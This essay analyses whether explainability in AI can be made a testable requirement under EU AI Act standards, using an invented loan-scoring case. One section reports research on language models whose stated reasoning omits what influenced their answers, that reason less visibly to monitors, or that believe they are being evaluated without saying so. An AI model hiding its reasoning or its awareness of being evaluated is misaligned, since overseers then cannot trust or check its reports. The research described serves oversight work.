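
In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), researchers at NIST and a co-author deal more directly with the difference between a plausible reason and a true one. They propose four principles for systems that have to be explainable, while accepting that not every AI system has to be. One of their examples is loan applications. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because of your payment history."

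- **Explanation** means that the system supplies some evidence or reason. The letter contains one, and under this principle it need not be correct, informative or even intelligible.
- **Meaningful** means that the intended recipient understands the explanation. The applicant would probably understand this one, though she might not know which payments the bank had in mind.
- **Explanation Accuracy** means that the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output. This letter passes if missed payments really did lower the score. The letter about her new job would fail.
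- **Knowledge Limits** means that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. If the vendor developed the tool on people with long credit histories in Europe and the applicant arrived from Brazil last year, the tool should withhold a score.

These aims can conflict. A full account of how every factor interacted might be accurate but useless to the applicant, while a single sentence is readable because it omits most of that detail. Phillips and colleagues accept this conflict and let the level of detail depend on the audience. A letter to the applicant could therefore be much shorter than a report to the bank's auditor and still satisfy both principles.

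An assessor could use the principles to criticise the bank's letter but could not fail it against a fixed test, because the report is not a formal standard and sets no thresholds. A vendor that claims to "meet" the principles is therefore mostly giving its own opinion of its product. In 2021, researchers were still working out how to measure whether people understand an explanation and whether it is accurate, and Phillips and colleagues describe their principles as a roadmap for that work.

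### The European drafts

The prEN 18229 series, which JTC 21 is drafting for the AI Act, should come closest to giving Article 13 the detail it lacks. The titles of its parts changed during 2026. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described part 2 as a standard on accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed logging as part 1, transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3.

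According to its scope, each part will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, such as the vendor in the loan case. The drafts contain requirements, so the vendor can fail to meet them, but how strict those requirements are is mostly not public.

The free sample of part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes the contents list, which shows that the draft has requirements for identifying which events a system should log and for storing, retaining and protecting the records. The draft covers events that help people analyse hazardous situations, that may indicate a substantial modification of the system, or that help the deployer monitor it in operation. For the bank, the last kind might include a sudden run of unusually low scores. The sample ends partway through the definitions,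 so it doesn't show how long records must be kept, or whether the draft sets a period at all.

The European draft incorporates requirements from other documents on risk management, quality management and logging. The logging document, ISO/IEC 24970, contains much of the technical detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains this as a division of labour in which ISO and IEC settle the technical side and the European draft connects it to the AI Act. A small vendor would therefore have to buy several documents to know what to put in one log.

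Part 3 also covers explanation, despite its title. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's contents list for the draft, includes a clause on helping "designated persons" interpret the system's outputs and another on material for training them. In the loan case, the designated person would be the loan officer. Other clauses cover functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and testing for automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. A vendor might test for this by showing loan officers some deliberately wrong scores and counting how often they accept them. The contents list does not show whether the draft requires anything that specific.

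Even less is public about part 2, although it covers the subject named in Article 13. StandICT.eu's page on the *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its title and a two-sentence scope. ETUC notes that projects in progress are subject to confidentiality requirements, and people who want details have to ask their national standards body. Drafts go on sale once they reach public enquiry, and DIN charges at least EUR 90.50 for part 1 and EUR 105.20 for part 3.

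Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public description of part 2 whether the vendor will have to give reasons for individual scores, test its instructions on real loan officers, or report error rates for particular groups in a fixed format. They also can't tell whether part 2 will build on the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy as part 1 builds on ISO/IEC 24970, though that is a natural guess because Europe has already adopted the taxonomy.

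### What the vendor writes and what the applicant sees

If the vendor uses ISO/IEC 12792 to organise the information it gives the bank, some entries might look like this. The headings come from the taxonomy, and the rest is invented.

| Heading | Vendor's entry | What the refused applicant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purposes | Scores consumer loan applications for a loan officer to review | A person should have considered the score |
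| Precluded uses | Applicants with less than 12 months of payment history in the EU | The bank should not have used the tool on her, if she arrived recently |
| Features extracted from input data | Income, missed payments, existing debts | Which kinds of data the tool uses |
| Functional correctness | Of past borrowers the tool would have rejected, 70% repaid | A low score is weak evidence that she would default |
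| Data provenance | Loans from four banks, 2017 to 2023 | Whether the data predates changes in the economy |
| Data biases and limitations | Few self-employed borrowers, with more errors among them | A good argument for a second look, if she is self-employed |

Some of these entries could help her argue with the bank, and the 70% figure might embarrass it. But they describe the tool in general, and none of them explains why the bank refused her. The bank receives the entries, and the taxonomy does not require it to pass any of them on to her.

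Her own case would appear elsewhere, if at all. A log designed under part 1, for the bank and the authorities, might show that version 3.2 of the tool gave her 560 points on a Tuesday morning. A display designed under part 3 might show the loan officer that missed payments had lowered her score by 60 points. The officer could copy that reason into the refusal letter, but the public parts of these drafts don't specify what the letter must contain. ISO/IEC TS 6254 comes closest, since it covers what an AI subject wants from an explanation, but it offers only guidance.

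The explanation the applicant can get therefore depends on what the bank required when it bought the tool, long before she applied. The bank could have required the "why" and "what if" functions that IEEE 7001 puts at levels 3 and 4 for users, and a log that keeps the points for each factor along with the total. If it required neither and the tool stored only her total of 560, even a conscientious loan officer may be unable to tell her which part of her record led to the refusal.

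## Whether explainability can be written as a testable requirement

If the bank had required a "why" function when it bought the scoring tool, someone would still have to check that the reasons on the loan officer's screen are the ones that produced the score. A standard helps most with this check when two testers working separately reach the same verdict. Product-safety standards often make this possible. Gornet and Maxwell mention fixed levels of fire resistance. Two laboratories that test the same type of door in a furnace should get about the same result.

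*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, states that a document containing only guidance cannot give a vendor the presumption of conformity. Standards for the Act therefore have to turn "the system shall be explainable" into a test that a product can fail.

### How SHAP explains one refusal

SHAP is a feature-attribution method, meaning it divides a model's output among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrowing a rule from game theory for sharing joint winnings among players. In credit scoring, the players are inputs such as income and missed payments, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

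One version of the invented scorecard deducts 60 points once for a missed card payment, a returned direct debit, or both. The applicant has both. Her income earns 120 points and her total is 560, below the 600 she needed. As the reference, the tester picks a typical successful borrower with 190 points for income and a clean record, who scores 690. SHAP has to distribute the 130-point gap among the inputs.

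The tester starts from the reference borrower and replaces one factor at a time with the applicant's own value, recording how much the score changes at each step. The order matters because the first payment problem introduced triggers the deduction and the second adds nothing. SHAP therefore averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

| Order of replacement | Income | Missed card payment | Returned debit |
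|---|---|---|---|
| Income, card, debit | −70 | −60 | 0 |
| Income, debit, card | −70 | 0 | −60 |
| Card, income, debit | −70 | −60 | 0 |
| Card, debit, income | −70 | −60 | 0 |
| Debit, income, card | −70 | 0 | −60 |
| Debit, card, income | −70 | 0 | −60 |
| **Average** | **−70** | **−30** | **−30** |

In general, with n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

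where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, and v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The shares always add up to the gap, here 130 points. Two testers with the same tool, the same application and the same reference will get the same three numbers, so as arithmetic SHAP passes the test easily.

The ranking of reasons depends on the reference the tester chooses. Suppose the second tester compares the applicant with a typical applicant instead of a typical successful borrower, and the typical applicant also has a clean record but gets only 140 points for income. The reference score is now 640. Income accounts for 20 of the missing points and each payment problem still accounts for 30, so income drops from the most important reason to the least important. Neither tester has made a mistake. American lenders already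 have a similar choice, because the official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with either all applicants or people near the pass mark.

In practice, explanation software requires further choices. Three factors have six possible orders, but 20 have more than two quintillion, so for many models the software uses only a sample of the orders, and two runs may differ slightly. Replacing factors one by one also creates people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by filling the gaps with values from people similar to the applicant. But then a factor the model doesn't use can receive a share because it is correlated with one the model does use. The applicant might read that her short time in her job counted against her when the model didn't use that factor at all.

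### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

SHAP is one of many methods. The German court used another when it ordered a scoring agency to leave out one item at a time. On this scorecard, that method gives each payment problem an influence of zero, while SHAP gives each one 30 points.

Explanation methods can disagree about real models too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six attribution methods on the same predictions, including some about German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most, in what order, or whether they counted for or against the person. More than four in five of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work, and many people in a follow-up survey resolved them by choosing a favourite method.

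Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Get Your Act Together* that if methods applied to the same data can give very different explanations, nobody has a trustworthy baseline to compare a new product against, at least until someone decides which aspects of an explanation matter and for whom. The methods can disagree without all being wrong, because they measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between an output and a reference value among the inputs, while leaving out one input shows what the output would have been without it. But a standard that required only "an explanation" would let a vendor try several methods and ship the most flattering result. Gornet and Maxwell expect manufacturers to choose fairness measures in the same way.

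A standards committee could get testers to agree by specifying one explanation method and one reference group, but it would then be deciding which reason the applicant receives.

A standard or law could also require models that people can read directly. With a points scorecard, for example, a tester can compare the stated reason with the written rule. Gyevnar and colleagues call explanations drawn from the model's own workings ante-hoc. These are true to the decision by design, whereas post-hoc explanations, which a separate method infers after the decision, may distort the causes. The researchers add that readable models are usually somewhat less accurate, though the difference may well be small for a loan file with a few dozen entries. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, calls the opacity of today's models "literally a legal blocker" where the law requires explanations,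 as in mortgage assessments. This is an obstacle for companies that sell such models, but it may be how the law was meant to protect mortgage applicants.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A bank could also give the whole loan file to a large language model and ask for a recommendation with reasons. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the bank could paste it into the refusal letter. This text would probably read better than a list of SHAP values, but it is also model output and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

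In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

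Both models are now well out of date, but the problem persists in newer ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger part of these models' work can therefore happen where a reader of the text won't see it, though this doesn't prove that the reasons they do write are false.

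The hint experiment could become a standard test. An assessor could submit 500 loan files twice, adding a line the second time that says the branch manager dislikes the applicant, and count how often the recommendation changes and how often the stated reasons mention the manager. Two assessors with the same files should get similar rates. The test would measure the model's failure rate, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons in any particular letter are accurate. If the reasons omit the manager in a quarter of the cases where the recommendation changed, an applicant can't tell whether hers would be one of them. A vendor could also train its model to pass a published test.

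### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the text a model produces by studying the network itself. This is hard because developers design only the training process. The network learns its own way of computing, so nobody has a blueprint for it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning a model's internal activity into sentences. It trains two language models together. The first describes in words a list of numbers taken from inside the model under study, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The more closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases where the model believed it was being evaluated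 but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

Two testers could agree on how well the numbers match, but that wouldn't show that a description is true, because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. In principle, training could produce wording that works as a code between the two models and misleads a human reader.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years on a more ambitious goal, which Lindsey describes as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that this had proven difficult, and that the team had moved towards safety work likely to pay off within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year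 earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the last layer of one kind of image model, where almost no neurons used to make sense, ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it holds up, understanding individual neurons is still some way from explaining why a bank refused a loan. Developers could not currently meet a standard that required a complete account of how a large model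 works.

### Who decides what is enough

Better methods would not settle how much explanation the applicant should get. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) count the degree of interpretability and transparency among the "hard normative questions" that AI raises. They define these as questions that people can answer only by choosing a particular interpretation of a value such as dignity or equality, or by deciding how far one interest should give way to another.

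In the loan case, the bank has several choices to make. It could tell the applicant the factor that counted most or the one she can most easily change, and these may differ. It could buy a simpler tool that gives better reasons but misjudges a few more borrowers. Dishonest applicants might also learn from a full explanation how to raise their scores. An engineer can measure the drawbacks of each option but can't determine by measurement whether the bank or the applicant should bear them.

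Standards bodies have tended to avoid such questions. Laux and colleagues describe how ISO developed ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility. ISO's consumer committee first wanted a document that auditors could certify companies against. An advisory group with members from business, labour, environmental groups and developing countries recommended guidance only, apparently so that these competing interests could reach a consensus. The group also warned that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, which it considered a matter for governments and intergovernmental organisations. The published standard contains no requirements, and ISO considers any offer to certify against it a misrepresentation.

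That option is hardly available under the AI Act, which needs standards that a product can pass or fail. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows what may happen instead. Auditors can certify companies against it, but Laux and colleagues note that on data quality it requires each organisation to define and document its own requirements, without any benchmark. A matching clause for the scoring tool might read, "The provider shall define what counts as an adequate explanation." Two auditors would agree on whether the vendor had written a definition, but they would have to pass it even if the definition was "a three-digit number". Laux and colleagues worry that such a certificate would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, while AI developers quietly answered the hard questions themselves.

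One objection is that safety standards contain value judgements too. Whoever decides that a door must hold back a fire for 30 minutes rather than 60 accepts some additional deaths to save money. Gornet and Maxwell answer that an AI system's test results depend heavily on the situation and the training data. They also argue on legal grounds that a fairness threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and that companies could declare themselves "fair enough" and stop improving. The legal argument applies only partly to explanations. Requiring a minimum number of reasons in a refusal letter doesn't license anyone to violate a right, and American credit rules have included fairly concrete requirements for decades. But regulators wrote those requirements under a statute. It is therefore possible to set a threshold for explanations, but whether a standards committee should set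 it remains an open question.

### Disclosure as the way out

Laux and colleagues propose that standards prescribe the evidence without setting the threshold, an approach they call "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would fix a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, which the people entitled to decide would use case by case. The tests could include explanations of single outputs and of the whole model, and the documents could include data sheets and impact assessments. Banks, regulators, judges, affected people and the organisations acting for them could ask for the results. Gornet and Maxwell endorse the idea.

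For the scoring tool, such a standard might require the vendor to report which explanation method and reference group it uses, how often a second method gives a different main reason, and what share of loan officers understood the display. A judge could then decide whether the explanation was good enough for someone refused a EUR 5,000 loan.

This seems to be the best use of a committee's skills, but someone still has to choose the minimum set of tests. If the committee leaves out the comparison with a second method, vendors can avoid reporting a result that could count against them. The proposal also goes beyond the Act's own reporting duties, as Laux and colleagues acknowledge. Article 13 requires the vendor to inform the bank, and a standard written to support it can't give the applicant a right to see the results. And if the standard requires only disclosure, a vendor could comply by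 truthfully reporting that its stated reasons were wrong in 40% of tests.

### Where the law and the research talk past each other

Both the objection and the reply depend on lawyers and engineers meaning the same thing by "explanation". Gyevnar and colleagues compared the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with research on explainable AI and found four places where the meanings differ.

The first is the scope of transparency. Researchers usually treat it as a property of an algorithm that can be examined in isolation. In law it is a means to other ends, such as letting people contest a decision or working out who is to blame for it. A tester could therefore confirm that a display reproduces the model's arithmetic perfectly, and a refused applicant might still have nothing she could use. This supports Laux and colleagues, since no measurement of the algorithm answers the legal question.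 It also complicates the idea of leaving everything else to judges, because, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, judges can't assess an algorithm without help from experts who share their concepts.

The second concerns definitions. Many explanation methods are themselves AI systems under the proposal's definition, so an assessor has to know whether to examine the scoring model and the software that explains it together or separately. Gyevnar and colleagues want them assessed together, because an explainer works well only when adjusted to its model. The proposal also left "output" unclear. The vendor has less to explain if the output is only the score of 560 than if it also includes the points for each factor.

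Third, the proposal gave little guidance on how to certify explanations, although a wrong explanation is arguably more harmful than none. If improving the explanation software counts as a substantial modification, the vendor must have the product reassessed, and may decide to keep the old software. The fourth mismatch is that the Act regulates training data in detail, while research on explanation has largely neglected how a dataset's properties affect what a system does.

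A committee could do most of this work. It can define "output", require testers to examine the model and its explainer as one product, and say how to test an update, all without taking a view on what the bank owes to people it turns down. Only the first mismatch is hard to address in a written requirement, because whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on the person, the decision and the procedure open to them.

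### What a standard can test now

Several parts of explainability can be written as testable requirements, as can most of what the AI Act means by transparency, but explainability as a whole cannot.

| Part | Could two testers agree now? | What a standard can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use, with error rates for each group | Yes, by checking the entries and recalculating the rates | Which error rate is acceptable |
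| Logs of the version, the inputs and the points | Yes | Who besides the bank may see them |
| An attribution with a fixed method and reference group | Yes, apart from small sampling differences | Whether these were the right choices |
| A claim such as "without the missed payments you would have scored 620" | Yes, by running the tool again | Which of several true claims to send |
| Whether loan officers understand the display | Partly, since results vary with the people tested | How many must understand it |
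| The reasons a language model writes | Only as a failure rate over many cases | Whether one particular letter is true |
| A complete account of a large model's mechanism | No | Whether the law should insist on one |
| Whether the applicant has enough to contest the refusal | No | All of it, so an authority or a judge has to decide |

The row on understanding is harder to test than it may look. Nannini and colleagues point to studies in which people misread explanations, looked for confirmation of their existing beliefs, or accepted the numbers uncritically. A loan officer who says the display is clear may still have misunderstood it, so a test would have to give officers a task, such as predicting how the score changes if the applicant pays off a debt.

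The claim about the missed payments is the most promising. A tester can check it on a scorecard or a neural network by changing the input and looking at the new score, without any theory of how the model works. For a language model, whose answers can vary from run to run, the tester would have to run the check repeatedly. The standard would also have to specify what value replaces the original entry. Requiring this check for every reason in a refusal letter, and a record of the result, would be a modest demand. It would catch a letter that gives the applicant's new job as a reason when the tool never used that information.

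## How a European standard acquires legal effect

Under EU law, a European standard has legal effect only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Until then, no authority has to give it any weight, even if a standards committee has adopted it. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European standardisation sets out the procedure leading to publication.

A harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has vouched for its content. This step is needed because a standardisation organisation could, in theory, answer the Commission's request with something "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. Smith treats the belief that every harmonised standard brings the presumption as one of the most common misunderstandings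 in the field.

### From request to citation

| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation request | The Commission, with a committee of member states | The committee objects, or CEN and CENELEC decline the request |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | They can't reach consensus |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, after anyone interested has commented | A negative vote, or comments that force a rewrite |
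| Formal vote | National standards bodies | A negative vote |
| Assessment | The Commission | The standard falls short of the request or the law |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | A formal objection from a member state or the European Parliament |

The European Commission controls the start and end of this procedure, but CEN and CENELEC decide the technical content. They are private associations that the Commission can't order to write standards, so a request takes effect only once they accept it. In its reply to questions the European Ombudsman asked in September 2025, the Commission stated that it may check whether a draft followed the proper procedure and matches the law, but may not otherwise interfere with the substance.

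Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as registered observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They don't vote or draft, but they explain the law to the experts and point out problems that would later prevent citation. The experts have good reason to take these warnings seriously, because they come from the office that will assess the finished standard. Outsiders can't easily follow these exchanges, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

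The formal vote is no longer always necessary. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that allow them to publish a draft AI Act standard directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. Skipping the formal vote removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text that the committee has revised in response to comments.

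### What the Commission requested on transparency

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it, chiefly to match the final law and set a new deadline. The topics and technical content were to stay the same. The new request covers ten areas, and the fourth is "transparency and information provisions for users of AI systems". In the loan case, the user is the bank.

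The Commission's request contains two sentences of specific instructions on transparency. JTC 21 must write specifications for transparency and for informing deployers, and these must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 13". The word "explainability" doesn't appear in the request. The instructions on accuracy are more detailed. The Commission defined the term, warned against confusing it with statistical accuracy, and told the committee to make providers select, declare and validate their metrics. On transparency, it could have asked for a test of whether stated reasons are true, or for a minimum level of detail, but it left both to the committee.

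JTC 21 might therefore satisfy the request with little more than a thorough template for the vendor's instructions for use. Even features that help explain an output need to be described only where applicable. However, a general rule in the request suggests that more may be needed, because it requires harmonised standards to include test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable.

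Other general rules prevent a standard's coverage of the Act from being overstated. Each standard must contain an annex, known as Annex Z, that shows which of its clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act. If the standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex must list what is missing. A clause that merely refers to another standard cannot count as covering the legal requirements addressed there. For example, if a clause in the transparency standard only required vendors to "apply ISO/IEC 12792", it could not count as covering Article 13.

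The request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission has already replaced it once to allow more time, and would probably have to act again if the transparency standard weren't ready by then. More requests are due in any case. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council called for standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and EU product legislation. Those standards would build on the AI Act standards already cited, so a weak transparency standard could become the basis for others.

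### The assessment checklist

The Commission has often hired outside consultants to assess standards before citing them. For the AI Act it relies on its own officials, who use the checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC for the consultants. Four of the checklist's criteria matter most for explainability. The clauses on the right are invented examples for the loan-scoring tool.

| Criterion | A clause that would probably fail |
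|---|---|
| The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices | "The provider shall use an appropriate explanation method." |
| Tests are reproducible and show compliance objectively | "An expert shall confirm that the reasons are convincing." |
| The standard doesn't interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | "A system that names two factors is sufficiently transparent under Article 13." |
| Requirements concern the product, not the company's competence or resources | "The provider shall employ a specialist in explainability." |

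A clause that fixed the attribution method and the reference group would meet the first two criteria, whatever one thinks of the choice.

The third is harder to satisfy, because the committee has to add detail to "sufficiently transparent" without interpreting it. The committee can write a requirement that doesn't mention the law, such as "The system shall display the points contributed by each factor", and link it to Article 13 in a table in Annex Z. In doing so, it still decides that a list of points is enough for a loan officer, and the Commission endorses that decision by citing the standard.

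In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre tested the checklist on all the existing drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the exercise had shown JTC 21 what was expected of it and had confirmed that Commission staff could do the final review. The Commission didn't say which drafts had which problems, so the state of the transparency draft at the time remains unclear.

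### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The Commission also considered whether existing international standards would be sufficient. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable AI management standard, which was the obvious candidate for Article 17 of the AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

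In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO management standards define risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation generally considers in relation to its own objectives. Suppose the scoring tool wrongly rejects a few hundred self-employed applicants a year. This may be a minor commercial risk for the vendor, since its customers are banks and none has complained, but it is the harm to applicants that the Act is supposed to prevent. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess effects on individuals, but a vendor can still run a good management system for its own goals without putting legal compliance first.

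A vendor can show an authority an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of careful work, but the certificate doesn't oblige the authority to presume conformity. The 2025 request applies the same reasoning to every topic, allowing European standards to build on ISO and IEC documents only if those documents are compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives. The ISO/IEC draft that counts an after-the-fact justification as an explanation might not meet this condition, at least if JTC 21 used it to specify how a loan officer should interpret a score.

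### EN 18286, the first cited standard

JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, instead. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July and in legal effect from 14 October, following the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It was the first AI Act standard to take legal effect, and as of early December 2026 it seems to be the only one.

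CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system at organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The underlying legal provision, Article 17, requires a provider to have, among other things, written procedures for design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and dealing with authorities.

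The presumption concerns how the vendor organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Addressing a topic in a company procedure is different from covering the Act's article on that topic, though a salesperson could easily present the standard as certification for the whole AI Act. A vendor might have an excellent procedure for writing, reviewing and updating its instructions for use, but the instructions the bank receives might still omit which borrowers the tool misjudges. EN 18286 is not the transparency standard, and following it gives the vendor no presumption that the product meets Article 13.

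When a standard makes another one indispensable through a normative reference, following the first requires following the second. Smith notes that the draft of EN 18286 deliberately avoided such references and used mapping tables in informative annexes instead, which left organisations free to choose their technical methods. As a result, a method that a vendor picks from one of those tables is not covered by the presumption of conformity.

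In the 2024 wording, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity to high-risk systems for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. An authority could therefore argue that no standard can create a presumption for quality management. The legislators seem to have expected otherwise, since the Digital Omnibus refers to cited standards that give the presumption for "requirements or obligations" of the Act, and Section 3 contains the obligations. The checklist is also an awkward fit, because Article 17 makes it hard for a standard about how a company organises itself to avoid setting requirements for the company.

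### What the presumption does and where it stops

The European Commission explains in its public FAQ that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a cited transparency standard required vendors to verify every displayed reason by rerunning the tool. The loan vendor does this and passes. A year later, an authority watches loan officers at work and finds that most of them misread the display and give applicants the wrong reason. The authority can still decide that the tool isn't sufficiently transparent, because the presumption is rebuttable. But it would have to prove this with evidence about the product, and the vendor could answer that it had done everything the Commission endorsed.

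The vendor gets this advantage only if it followed the standard, and nobody outside the company checks that before the sale, because under Article 43 providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity. The rules are stricter for some biometric systems, whose providers may rely on self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Those providers can therefore avoid an external audit by applying a cited standard. For the loan vendor, the standard is useful mainly when an authority questions its compliance.

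The presumption also covers only the requirements listed in the standard's Annex Z, because Article 40 grants it "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. If the annex to a transparency standard covered the general instructions but left out performance on specific groups of people, the vendor would have to show for itself that it met the requirement on groups.

Following the standard remains voluntary. A vendor may use IEEE 7001, an ISO/IEC document or its own internal specification to show that it complies, but it must then demonstrate in its quality management documentation how that specification meets the legal requirement. Smith expects this route to be particularly important until more standards are cited. It requires more writing and leaves more room for an authority to disagree, but it may suit a vendor whose product does something the committee never considered.

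### When a standard is bad or missing

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard doesn't entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. If the standard's reference hasn't been published yet, the Commission can then publish it, publish it with a restriction, or refuse to publish it. If the reference has already been published, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw it. For example, if the transparency standard let vendors report only one average error rate for all borrowers, Parliament could object, and the Commission could exclude that clause from the presumption of conformity while leaving the rest in force.

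The refused applicant, the bank and consumer organisations have no such right and would have to persuade a government or Parliament to act for them. The Commission would also be judging a standard it had approved, possibly only months before.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if no cited standard covers the requirements and none is expected within a reasonable time. It can do so only if the standardisation organisations have refused a request, missed the deadline, delivered something that doesn't match the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission also has to consult an advisory forum and obtain the opinion of a committee of member states.

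Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, so they are meant as a stopgap.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays but was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage. It preferred to support JTC 21, whose standards it values for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It said that it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

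The Act itself encourages this patience. Under a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an online copy of the law, the Commission should consider a standard's technical complexity before it responds to a delay with common specifications. In its 2025 request, the Commission justified the new deadline by describing the subject as "technically complex and novel". That description probably fits almost any AI standard, so the Commission could nearly always use it to justify waiting.

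It is reasonable for the Commission to wait as long as a decent standard is on its way. A small group of officials might not write a better one on their own, and a second set of rules that lasted only a year would annoy everyone who had just implemented it. The case for waiting is weaker for the parts of transparency that need little invention, such as the format in which a vendor reports error rates, because the Commission could specify those without settling how to explain a neural network. Guidance would be quicker, but it gives a vendor no presumption of conformity and doesn't bind a court.

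### The loan vendor's two situations

Suppose the vendor launches a new version of its scoring tool in January 2028, a month after the rules for loan scoring start to apply. If a transparency standard is in place by then, the vendor buys the standard, reads Annex Z and builds the display and the instructions for use accordingly. It runs the tests the standard prescribes and keeps the results. The vendor writes its own justification for anything the annex leaves out. When an authority asks why the display shows points for each factor but not how certain the score is, the vendor can point to the clause it followed. If that clause covers uncertainty, the authority has to show why the law requires more.

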